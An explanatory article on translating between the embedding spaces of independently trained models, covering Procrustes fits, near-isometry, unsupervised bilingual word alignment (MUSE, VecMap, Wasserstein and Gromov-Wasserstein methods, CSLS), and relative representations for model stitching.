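# Translating between the embedding spaces of independently trained models without paired data

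## What does it mean to translate between two embedding spaces?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that an AI model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. A model that produces embeddings is called an encoder, and all the vectors it can produce make up its embedding space. Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings because comparing two vectors takes at most a few thousand multiplications, however long the original documents are.

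Two encoders trained separately usually don't use the same coordinates. Translating between their spaces means taking a vector from the first encoder and computing the vector the second would have produced for the same input. Ordinary linear algebra is enough when the same inputs can be run through both encoders. The problem becomes hard when nobody knows which vectors in the two spaces correspond. Researchers first studied this harder problem with words in different languages, and later with whole texts and images.

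### How training places similar things together

Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words which occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. The word2vec program of 2013 turned this idea into a training rule, which Rettenmeier describes in *Word Embeddings* (2020). For each word in a large body of text, the program adjusts the word's vector to raise its dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add the results) with the vectors of neighbouring words, typically five on either side. It also lowers the dot product with the vectors of a handful of randomly drawn words. "Coffee" and "tea" have similar neighbours, so their vectors receive similar adjustments and end up close together.

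Current encoders take in whole passages, but the principle has changed little. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe how Google trains its encoder on pairs that belong together, such as a question q and a passage p that answers it. In simplified form, the training minimises

loss = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) / ( e^(s(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q,p′)/τ) ) ]

where p′ runs over passages that belong to other questions, τ is a constant, and s is the cosine similarity:

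cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the dot product and ‖x‖ is the length of x, so the cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Lowering the loss pulls each question towards its own passage and pushes it away from the other passages. Google's developer guide *Embeddings* illustrates the result with three questions, about the meaning of life, the purpose of existence and baking a cake. A good encoder gives the first two a much higher cosine with each other than with the third.

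### Same cosines, different coordinates

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) that the usual losses for training embedding models depend only on distances or dot products, which don't change when the whole space is rotated or reflected. Two training runs can therefore reach equally good solutions whose embedding spaces have different orientations.

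Three invented two-dimensional word vectors illustrate the effect. The second model's space is the first model's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

| Word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| car | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Every coordinate has changed, but the cosine between each pair of words is the same in both models. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product. For cat and dog it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 in the first model and (−0.6) × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 in the second. For cat and car it is 0.28 in both models, and for dog and car it is 0. But the second model's car has exactly the coordinates of the first model's dog, so searching the second model's vectors with the first model's "dog" would return "car", with a cosine of 1.

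Real models behave much like this. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) reports two word2vec runs with identical settings and data. Their plots look different at first glance, but one is roughly a rotation of the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues compared text encoders built on different base networks. Two embeddings of the same text had average cosines between −0.03 and 0.04, which is what unrelated vectors would give. Google tells its customers that its two embedding models have incompatible spaces, and that anyone who upgrades must embed all their data again.

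Separately trained models can still share much of their coordinate system if they start from the same base network. Three of the encoders that Jha and colleagues tested start from BERT. Without translation, the cosines among those three were 0.38 to 0.68, and the nearest neighbour was the right one at least 99% of the time.

The orientation of a real encoder's embedding space is also not completely arbitrary. Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) note in *DuoJEPA* that normalisation layers inside a network treat some directions differently from others. For Gemini Embedding 2, Google also applies the loss separately to the first 768 and the first 1,536 of the 3,072 numbers in each vector, so that customers can shorten the vectors. A rotation that mixes those blocks would change the loss.

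### Orthogonal maps and the Procrustes fit

The quarter turn above is an orthogonal map. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Then (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v, so Q preserves every dot product, and therefore every length, distance and angle. Orthogonal maps comprise the rotations and the reflections, including any reordering of the coordinates. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives the usual reason for preferring them. Later uses of the vectors often depend only on angles, so a map that preserves angles would lose no information that those uses need.

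Suppose now that n items have known embeddings in both spaces, x₁ … xₙ in the first and y₁ … yₙ in the second. The Procrustes fit is the orthogonal Q that makes the total squared error Σ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖² as small as possible. Schönemann published a closed-form solution in 1966. The derivation, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues include in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), is short:

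1. Expand the square. Q leaves lengths alone, so the error equals Σ‖xᵢ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 Σ yᵢ·Qxᵢ. Only the last term depends on Q, and the task becomes to make Σ yᵢ·Qxᵢ as large as possible.
2. Write the items as the columns of two matrices X and Y, and form M = YXᵀ. The sum in step 1 equals tr(QᵀM), where tr adds up the diagonal entries.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. Any matrix factors in this way, with U and V orthogonal and S diagonal, its entries s₁, s₂, … never negative. The sum is then s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.
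4. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, and that happens when Q = UVᵀ.

With cat and dog as the only known pairs, M has rows (−0.96, −1.00) and (1.00, 0.96), and the recipe returns the quarter turn, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Applied to the first model's vector for car, this matrix gives the correct vector, (0.6, 0.8), although car was not used in the fit. Cat alone would not have been enough, because a reflection also maps cat to its partner but puts car almost 150 degrees from the correct vector.

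Procrustes can be adapted to spaces with different numbers of dimensions, although matching dimensions are often cited as a requirement, as in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). A semi-orthogonal matrix, which embeds the smaller space rigidly in the larger one, can replace Q. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues do this in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026).

### The near-isometry assumption

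The Procrustes recipe always returns some orthogonal map, however badly the two spaces match. The map is only useful if distances between items are nearly the same in both, and this is the near-isometry assumption. (The word-embedding literature calls it approximate isomorphism.)

Maystre and colleagues bound the error that remains when the two models' dot products only nearly agree. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the models' dot products, taken over all pairs of items, and let D be the number of dimensions. After the best orthogonal fit, the average squared distance between a translated vector and its target is at most √(2D)·δ. For vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, δ = 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.39, which corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.80. At δ = 0.05 the bound is 1.96, barely below 2, the squared distance between vectors at right angles. Actual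 fits can be much better than this worst-case bound, but it guarantees little unless the dot products already agree very closely.

Training does not guarantee that agreement for word vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that the objectives of word2vec and similar models depend on the word vectors V and the context vectors U only through the product UV. Multiplying V by any invertible matrix C and U by its inverse leaves that product unchanged, since (UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV. The new vectors fit the text equally well but can have different cosines. An encoder like Google's has less of this freedom, because its loss depends directly on the cosines between the final embeddings.

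Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a more encouraging theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They study encoders that learn to give similar embeddings to two observations of the same scene, and show that in an idealised setting these encoders learn the same embedding up to one rotation, even when one takes images and the other takes text. The proof assumes that every input completely determines the state of the world, that the training pairs relate the same states in each medium, and that training reaches an optimum that is unique up to rotation. Image captions violate the first assumption because they describe only part of a photograph.

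Gokmen and colleagues jointly trained encoders for paired data, such as chest X-rays and their written reports, and a translator between the two embedding spaces. The learned translation was close to a single scaled rotation, but the rotational relation was much weaker in a control trained without the translation objective. I would therefore measure whether the spaces of two given models are nearly isometric rather than assume it from the theorem.

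### Many pairs, a few anchors, no pairs

How much anyone knows about the correspondence decides which methods apply.

With many pairs, a Procrustes fit is enough to translate between the spaces. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the two spaces differ only by a rotation in k dimensions, k pairs in general position determine that rotation. Typically, many pairs are available because a company has retrained a model and still has all the old items. Maystre and colleagues tested this case on film ratings, retraining a model on successive months of data. Without alignment, comparing old and new vectors failed to retrieve similar films. Of the alignment methods they compared, Procrustes retrieved similar films best, ahead of a linear map that could also stretch the space.

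An anchor is a reference item whose embedding is known in both spaces. A few anchors cannot determine the map by themselves. Fifty anchors in a 768-dimensional space, for example, leave at least 718 directions undetermined. The rest of the map has to be inferred from the shape of the unpaired data. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) tests this on images and captions. At every number of pairs it compares, a method that uses the pairs together with unpaired data does better than a Procrustes fit on the same pairs alone.

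Unpaired translation means learning a map between two embedding spaces from an unlabelled collection of vectors in each, possibly computed from different texts. Summary statistics may not help. If both collections have mean zero and equal, uncorrelated spread in every direction, rotating either one leaves its mean and covariance unchanged, so these statistics cannot identify the right rotation. Finer structure, such as the similarities between individual vectors, can sometimes identify it. With the labels removed from the toy example, each space still contains one pair of words with similarity 0.96, one with 0.28 and one with 0. Car is the word outside the 0.96 pair, cat is the word whose similarity to car is 0.28, and dog is the remaining word. Methods for unpaired translation look for similar patterns among thousands of noisy vectors.

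That toy solution is a matching, which pairs the members of one given set with those of another. Matching requires that the second set already contain the counterparts. Jha and colleagues stress that somebody holding a stolen database of embeddings has no such second set, and needs a function that generates the vector an unseen text would have in the other space. Their system, vec2vec, learns such a function without pairs. Solving either task helps with the other, since a good matching supplies pairs for a Procrustes fit, and a good map yields a matching by nearest neighbours.

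### Scoring a translation

To score a map F, researchers hold out n items whose embeddings they know in both spaces, uᵢ in the source space and vᵢ in the target space. They translate each uᵢ and rank all n target vectors by their closeness to F(uᵢ). The position of the correct vector, vᵢ, in this ranking is rᵢ.

| Measure | Definition | Perfect | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | average of cos(F(uᵢ), vᵢ) | 1 | depends on the target space |
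| Top-1 accuracy | share of items with rᵢ = 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Mean rank | average of rᵢ | 1 | about n/2 |
| FOSCTTM | average of (rᵢ − 1)/(n − 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

FOSCTTM stands for "fraction of samples closer than the true match". Some papers, such as *Scalable unsupervised alignment of general metric and non-metric structures* (2024), compute it in both directions, and *Propensity Score Alignment of Unpaired Multimodal Data* (2024) gives its chance value as 0.5. In the toy example, comparing the two models without translation gives a mean cosine of 0, a top-1 accuracy of one third, a mean rank of 2 and a FOSCTTM of 0.5, which are exactly the values guessing would give. After the Procrustes fit, all four are perfect.

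Mean cosine is hard to interpret without a ranking measure, because the two can disagree badly. In one baseline that Jha and colleagues ran, translating from the encoder Granite to the encoder E5 gave a mean cosine of 0.83 but a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 and a mean rank of about 3,570 out of 8,192. This can happen when a model's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so that even a wrong target has a high cosine.

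Unlike FOSCTTM, top-1 accuracy has the drawback of depending on how many candidates there are. But a small FOSCTTM can make a translation look more accurate than it is. With 100,000 candidates, a FOSCTTM of 0.01 means that about 1,000 wrong items rank ahead of the right one. For comparison, Schnaus and colleagues report 0.0006 for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, scores the two spaces themselves, before anyone has fitted a map. With items as columns again, and each coordinate shifted to average zero over the items, the formula in Kornblith and colleagues becomes

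CKA = ‖YXᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to write out each model's table of dot products between all pairs of items, and take the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves it unchanged, whereas stretching a space in one direction generally does not. The directions in which the data vary most dominate the score, so a high CKA can hide disagreement about detail.

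CKA also requires both models' embeddings of the same items, in the same order. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, include this requirement in their definition of every such similarity measure. Schnaus and colleagues find that CKA is a good predictor of when alignment without pairs will succeed, but computing it requires true pairs.

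## How can the words of two languages be matched without a dictionary?

The first unpaired translations that could compete with dictionary-based ones came in 2017, between the word vectors of different languages. Linguists call this task bilingual lexicon induction, which means using text in two languages to find which words are translations of each other. Attempts go back to 1995, when researchers compared word statistics instead of learned embeddings.

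### A linear map from a seed dictionary

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the English and Spanish vectors for the numbers one to five and for some animals. After rotation by hand, the two plots had similar arrangements. They explained the similarity by saying that all common languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as a cat being smaller than a dog.

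They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, looked up their translations in Google Translate, and fitted the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the vector of a word and zᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and returned the target word with the highest cosine. Unlike a Procrustes fit, this map can stretch the space as well as rotate it. W need not be square either. The best English-to-Spanish results came from 800-dimensional English vectors and 200-dimensional Spanish ones.

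On the next 1,000 words, top-1 accuracy was 33% from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Comparing spellings gave only 13% and 5%. Training on several billion words of news text raised English-to-Spanish accuracy to 53%, and the right word was among the five nearest 75% of the time. English to Vietnamese reached 10%. The scoring counted synonyms as errors, and many wrong answers were close in meaning. For *imperio* (empire), the three best guesses were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny".

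### MUSE: an adversary in place of the dictionary

By 2017 other researchers had found that an orthogonal map works better than an unrestricted one, and that about twenty word pairs, or just the digits two languages share, can replace the 5,000. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) used no word pairs. Its system, MUSE, takes 300-dimensional vectors for the 200,000 most frequent words of each language. The vectors come from fastText, a descendant of word2vec, trained on each language's Wikipedia.

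MUSE first learns a rough map W by adversarial training, a contest between W and a second neural network called the discriminator. The discriminator receives a vector z and outputs D(z), its estimated probability that z is a translated source vector rather than a genuine target vector. It minimises

L_D = −average of log D(Wxᵢ) − average of log(1 − D(yⱼ))

which rewards it for telling the two kinds apart. W minimises the same expression with the labels exchanged:

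L_W = −average of log(1 − D(Wxᵢ)) − average of log D(yⱼ)

Training alternates between the two losses. Only the first term of L_W depends on W, and it falls when the discriminator mistakes translated vectors for genuine ones. Neither loss uses word pairs. W succeeds when the whole cloud of translated vectors has the same shape and position as the target cloud. Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the means and covariances of the two clouds, but this failed. They feed the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words, since the vectors of rare words are less reliable.

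After every step, a small correction keeps W close to orthogonal:

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

The correction changes each singular value s of W (the factor by which W stretches one direction) to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.01, a value of 1 stays at 1, while 1.1 shrinks to about 1.098 and 0.9 grows to about 0.902.

MUSE then refines the map W. It translates the frequent words and keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each word is the other's nearest. These pairs form a synthetic dictionary, and a Procrustes fit on it gives a better W. The better W yields a better dictionary, but repeating the cycle usually added less than one percentage point. MUSE also uses a corrected similarity score called CSLS, which the next subsection explains.

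Conneau and colleagues tested 1,500 words per language pair against all 200,000 target words, so that a random guess would be right about 0.0005% of the time. Top-1 accuracy from English, in per cent, was:

| Method | Spanish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial map only | 69.8 | 29.1 | 18.5 |
| With Procrustes refinement | 79.1 | 37.3 | 30.9 |
| With refinement and CSLS lookup | 81.7 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
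| Procrustes on 5,000 known pairs, CSLS lookup | 81.4 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

For Spanish, MUSE did slightly better than the fit on a real dictionary. One likely reason is that the synthetic dictionary can contain more than 5,000 pairs. For Russian and Chinese, the fit on a real dictionary still scored eight to ten points higher. From English to Esperanto, a language with little translated text, MUSE scored 28.2%, compared with 29.3% with a dictionary. Translating Esperanto sentences word by word gave results such as "sorry sometimes speaks with my neighbor across the barrier", where "sorry" should be "I".

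### Hubs and the CSLS correction

Even a good map gives poor translations if a few target words, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of very many translated vectors. In *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) fitted a linear map from English to Italian on 5,000 word pairs, applied it to 1,500 other English words, and counted how often each Italian word appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours of a translated vector. The worst hubs appeared 40 times or more. With the true Italian vectors as queries instead, no word appeared more than 11 times.

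The hubs were mostly junk from the training text, such as "blockmonthoff" and the date "11/09/2002", which came out as the translation of "backwardness". Hubs are a general feature of high-dimensional spaces. As the number of dimensions grows, the cosines between vectors become more alike, so a small advantage, such as lying close to the average of all the queries, can put one vector near the top of many lists.

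Dinu and colleagues got around the problem by reversing the ranking. For each Italian word, they ranked all the translated English vectors. They then matched each English word with the Italian word for which it ranked highest. With 5,000 training pairs, this raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7%.

The CSLS score in MUSE (short for cross-domain similarity local scaling) corrects the cosine itself:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

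Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the translated vector and its K nearest target vectors, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target vector y and its K nearest translated vectors. A hub has a large r_S, so its score is lowered more than the scores of other words. Conneau and colleagues set K to 10 and found that 5 or 50 gave essentially the same results.

A small example with invented cosines and K = 2 shows the effect:

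| | gatto | cane | treno | 11/09/2002 | r_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| dog | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| train | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| **r_S** | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.63 | |

Cosine alone translates all three English words to the date. With CSLS, "cat" scores 2 × 0.60 − 0.62 − 0.51 = 0.07 with *gatto* and 2 × 0.64 − 0.62 − 0.63 = 0.03 with the date, so CSLS picks *gatto*. The other two translations also score higher than the date, with 0.07 against 0.01 for *cane* and 0.20 against −0.01 for *treno*. The term r_T is the same for every candidate translation of a given word, so it can't change their order. It matters when the search runs from a target word to the source words, as the test for mutual nearest neighbours requires.

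CSLS raised the English-to-Spanish accuracy of an ordinary Procrustes fit from 77.4% to 81.4%. *Loss in Translation* (2018) trained the map on known pairs with CSLS as the objective. The map did 0.8 points better when it did not have to be orthogonal. Word translation therefore does not require a map that preserves every distance, although this constraint makes a map much easier to find without paired data.

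### VecMap: starting from sorted similarities

Adversarial training is unstable. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) ran MUSE ten times per language pair on vectors trained on web pages and news, which are harder to match than vectors trained on Wikipedia. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 5%. With MUSE's default settings, three of ten runs succeeded for English–Italian, and none for English–Finnish.

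Their own system, VecMap, finds its starting point by direct calculation. It computes the similarity of each word to every other word in the same language. The resulting list of numbers doesn't depend on the orientation of the space, but its entries follow the order of the vocabulary, and nobody knows how the two vocabularies correspond. Sorting each list by size removes that obstacle. In the toy example of the previous section, the sorted lists are:

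- cat: 0.96, 0.28
- dog: 0.96, 0
- car: 0.28, 0

The second model gives exactly the same three lists, and pairing equal lists identifies every word.

The method is much weaker on real spaces, which are only roughly alike. VecMap applies it to the 4,000 most frequent words, using a matrix square root of the similarity table, which works better in practice. For English and Italian, only 0.52% of the resulting dictionary was correct. The map fitted to this dictionary gave true translation pairs an average cosine of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted to real pairs.

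This faint signal is enough to start a self-learning loop:

1. Fit the best orthogonal map to the current dictionary.
2. Translate all the words with that map, and make a new dictionary from the nearest neighbours.
3. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Artetxe and colleagues had shown a year earlier that such a loop can learn a good map from 25 known word pairs. From a weaker start, it tends to settle on a bad solution that no single step improves. VecMap therefore adds noise by ignoring a random 90% of the similarities in each round at first, which keeps the dictionary changing. It uses more of them whenever progress stalls. It also builds the dictionary in both directions, restricts it to the 20,000 most frequent words, and uses CSLS.

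The method of Artetxe and colleagues succeeded in all ten runs for every language pair. Its average accuracy was 48.1% for English–Italian and 32.6% for English–Finnish. MUSE's best run on English–Finnish reached 1.6%. The strongest earlier method that used a 5,000-pair dictionary reached 45.3% and 32.9%, respectively. When Artetxe and colleagues either replaced the sorted-similarity start with a random one or removed CSLS, accuracy fell almost to zero for every pair. The noise was necessary only for Finnish.

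### Wasserstein-Procrustes: one objective for the map and the matching

Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, look for the map and the dictionary together. With n words in each language, their objective is

minimise over Q and π: Σᵢ ‖Qxᵢ − y_π(i)‖²

where Q is orthogonal and π is a permutation, which assigns each source word i its own target word π(i). If π is known, this is the ordinary Procrustes problem. If Q is known, it is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a time that grows as n³. The minimum over π is, up to a constant factor, the squared Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, the least total cost of moving one onto the other. Mathematicians still study the joint problem. *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (2026) analyses an idealised version with random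 Gaussian vectors.

Solving for Q and π in turn soon gets stuck in a bad solution, even on small problems. Grave and colleagues instead draw a random batch of 500 words from each language, find the best matching between the batches, move Q slightly in the direction that improves it, and restore Q to an orthogonal matrix. Many individual matches must be wrong, because most words in one batch have no translation in the other. But each batch is a sample of its language's cloud, and over thousands of steps Q moves one cloud towards the other. Larger batches represent the clouds better. Increasing the batch size from 100 words to 1,600 raised English-to-Spanish accuracy before refinement from 68.5% to 76.3%, and increased the running time from under two minutes to 22 minutes.

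*Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2018) has a similar aim and uses iterative closest point, which alternates between matching words and refitting the mapping. This method needs many random starts. Grave and colleagues need only one start because they compute a good one from a different form of the problem.

### The quadratic assignment problem

That form contains no rotation. For a fixed matching π, the derivation of the Procrustes fit in the previous section showed that the best Q makes Σ y_π(i)·Qxᵢ equal to the sum of the singular values of M = YXᵀ, with the columns of Y in the order π gives them. The best matching is the one that makes this sum largest. Grave and colleagues replace the sum with the sum of squares, which is easier to compute. It equals

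Σᵢₖ (xᵢ·xₖ)(y_π(i)·y_π(k))

and only involves dot products within each language. Making it as large as possible is the same as solving

minimise over π: Σᵢₖ (xᵢ·xₖ − y_π(i)·y_π(k))²

because the squared terms add up to the same total for every π. In words, find the matching under which the two tables of similarities agree best.

Finding the best matching is a quadratic assignment problem. Economists first posed it for factories and sites, where the cost of putting a factory on a site depends on where its trading partners go. Likewise, whether "cat" should match *gatto* depends on what "dog" matches. In the toy example there are six possible matchings. The correct one has an error of 0, exchanging cat and dog gives an error of 0.31, and the other four give errors between 1.85 and 3.69. Real vocabularies have too many matchings to check one by one, since even 20 words allow 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The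 problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Grave and colleagues make the matching problem tractable by allowing fractional matches. They replace the permutation with a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1. The problem then has no false minima, and they solve it for the 2,500 most frequent words. A Procrustes fit to the fractional matches gives the starting Q. In a test on two English embeddings trained with different algorithms, the fractional solution matched none of the test words correctly, but using it as the starting point led to 98.5% accuracy, compared with 59% from random starts.

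### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, use fractional matches throughout. Let C be the table of cosine distances between the words of one language and C′ the table for the other. They solve

minimise over Γ: Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

where Γᵢⱼ ≥ 0 says how strongly source word i matches target word j, and every row and column of Γ has the same fixed total. If each row of Γ had only one non-zero entry, Γ would be a permutation and this would again be a quadratic assignment problem. The objective compares distances only with distances, so the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

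The algorithm starts from a rough Γ and repeats two steps:

1. For every possible pair (i, j), compute how badly the distances from i would disagree with the distances from j if all other words matched as Γ currently proposes.
2. Treat these numbers as the costs of an ordinary transport problem and solve it for a new Γ. A smoothing term makes this fast, since the solution then needs only repeated rescaling of the rows and columns.

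The fixed totals also prevent a hub from being matched to many source words. A personal computer could handle 20,000 words per language, and a Procrustes fit to their matches extended the map to the rest of the vocabulary. This took 37 minutes per language pair on average, whereas MUSE took 957 minutes on the same processor.

Embedding spaces trained on dissimilar texts need an extra step, because distances can vary more in one than in the other. Rescaling both distance tables to the same range raised English-to-Spanish accuracy on the harder vectors from 12.5% to 37.6%. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) has since used the quadratic assignment problem to match images with text.

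### Close and distant languages

The table gives top-1 accuracy, in per cent, for translation from English. The first three columns use Wikipedia vectors, and the last three use vectors from web pages. For MUSE and VecMap, the web columns show the best of ten runs.

| Method | Spanish | German | Russian | Italian (web) | German (web) | Finnish (web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000-pair dictionary | 81.4 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 32.9 |
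| MUSE | 81.7 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 1.6 |
| VecMap | – | – | – | 48.5 | 48.5 | 33.5 |
| Wasserstein-Procrustes | 82.8 | 75.4 | 43.7 | – | – | – |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 81.7 | 71.9 | 45.1 | 49.2 | 46.5 | 18.3 |

For Spanish and German, every unpaired method that worked came close to or beat the results obtained with a dictionary. The choice of method made little difference, and gaps of one or two points are too small to rank the methods. The Russian results can't be used to rank them either, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list 52.4% for MUSE, while its developers reported 44.0%.

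Linguistic distance matters more. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, report that MUSE scored 82.3% for French, 34.6% for Hindi and 5.1% for Korean. Their estimate of how far each pair of spaces is from isometric was 0.17 for English and French and 0.92 for English and Korean, and it correlated strongly with MUSE's failures across the language pairs. A dictionary-based method scored 37.5% for Korean, so the Korean vectors contained usable information that the unpaired search missed. Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty (2020), in *LNMap*, cite a test in which VecMap also failed, scoring zero or nearly zero on 87 of 210 language pairs.

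The benchmark may also overstate how well these methods work. MUSE includes dictionaries for 110 language pairs, and *Comparable Corpora* (2025) points out that many of the entries are the same word in both languages. None of the methods above uses spelling, but matching a name to itself is a poor test of whether a system has found the meaning of ordinary words.

### What word vectors offer that sentences do not

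All these methods rely on each language having a limited number of common words, most of which have a counterpart among the common words of the other language. The 20,000 most frequent words in each language should therefore include most of the correct translations. Matching them one to one is a reasonable approximation, since an English word had 1.2 Italian translations on average in the dictionary that Dinu and colleagues used. However, Grave and colleagues admit that one-to-one matching is "not always realistic", and Mikolov and colleagues had to join Vietnamese words into phrases because Vietnamese divides text into words differently.

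A language model also has a finite vocabulary of tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. *TokAlign++* (2026) treats the token vocabularies of two models as two languages and aligns them with the same techniques.

Sentences have no such list. Two large collections of sentences, gathered independently, may contain hardly any pairs with the same meaning, in which case no correct permutation exists. Conneau and colleagues could use a map learned from words to match sentences because they represented each sentence as a weighted average of its word vectors. They found the right Italian translation of an English sentence among 200,000 candidates 65.9% of the time. A modern text encoder computes one vector for the whole passage, so a translator between two such encoders has to learn from the passages themselves.

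## What can relative representations and model stitching do with shared examples?

Anyone who can run two text encoders can create shared examples by giving both the same few hundred sentences. Relative representations use such examples as anchors, which makes vectors from different encoders comparable without fitting a map between them. Model stitching instead trains a small connecting layer between two networks on labelled examples. Researchers mostly use it to test whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way, but it can succeed even when they do not.

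### Cosines to shared anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, describe each input by its similarity to K anchors a₁ … a_K. Every encoder embeds the anchors for itself. If E(x) is an encoder's embedding of x, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = [ cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(a_K)) ]

This list has K entries no matter how many dimensions the encoder's embeddings have. Entry j measures how similar x is to anchor j, whichever encoder computed it.

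Suppose the second encoder's vectors are the first encoder's vectors after an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and a rescaling by a positive number. Neither operation changes the angles between vectors, and cosine similarity depends only on those angles, so both encoders give x the same relative representation.

If cat and dog are the anchors in the toy example, and the second model's vectors are twice as long as before, both models represent car as (0.28, 0). These numbers are car's cosines to cat and dog in the first model. In the second model, car is at (1.2, 1.6), cat at (−1.2, 1.6) and dog at (−1.6, 1.2), so the cosines are (−1.44 + 2.56)/4 = 0.28 and (−1.92 + 1.92)/4 = 0. A new word, van, is at (0.6, −0.8) in the first model and (1.6, 1.2) in the second, and both models represent it as (0, −0.28).

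Adding the same constant to every vector changes the cosines, so Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside most networks to keep the embeddings centred.

The first test of relative representations used English word vectors from fastText and word2vec, trained on different texts. Before the conversion, the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01. After conversion with 300 randomly chosen words as anchors, the average over about 20,000 words was 0.86. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/r, where r is the word's own rank among its neighbours in the other space, so 1 is perfect) was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. A word's nearest neighbour in the other space was therefore nearly always the word itself.

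### Joining an encoder to another encoder's decoder

Here, a decoder is the part of a model that turns an embedding into an output, such as a class or a reconstructed image. Moschella and colleagues trained decoders on relative representations from one encoder, then used them on relative representations from another encoder without further training, a method they call zero-shot stitching.

They tested the effect of random seeds on autoencoders, which compress an image into a vector and then reconstruct it. They trained each autoencoder five times and joined encoders and decoders from different runs. With ordinary vectors, the mean squared error averaged 101 over four image datasets. With relative representations and 500 anchors, it averaged 8.2, compared with 2.8 when the encoder and decoder came from the same run.

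For text, they combined different architectures and different languages. The table gives F1 scores (in per cent), which measure classification accuracy by balancing false alarms against misses. The first four rows are averages over combinations of four English encoders. In the last three, a classifier trained on the output of an English encoder is applied to reviews in another language, encoded by an encoder for that language.

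| Task | Same encoder, relative | Other encoder, ordinary vectors | Other encoder, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 88.1 | 21.5 | 75.9 |
| Topic (DBpedia) | 97.4 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Amazon review, good or bad | 85.1 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| Amazon review, fine-grained rating | 48.9 | 19.0 | 33.2 |
| Good or bad, Spanish | 90.1 | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| Good or bad, French | 90.1 | 54.4 | 78.5 |
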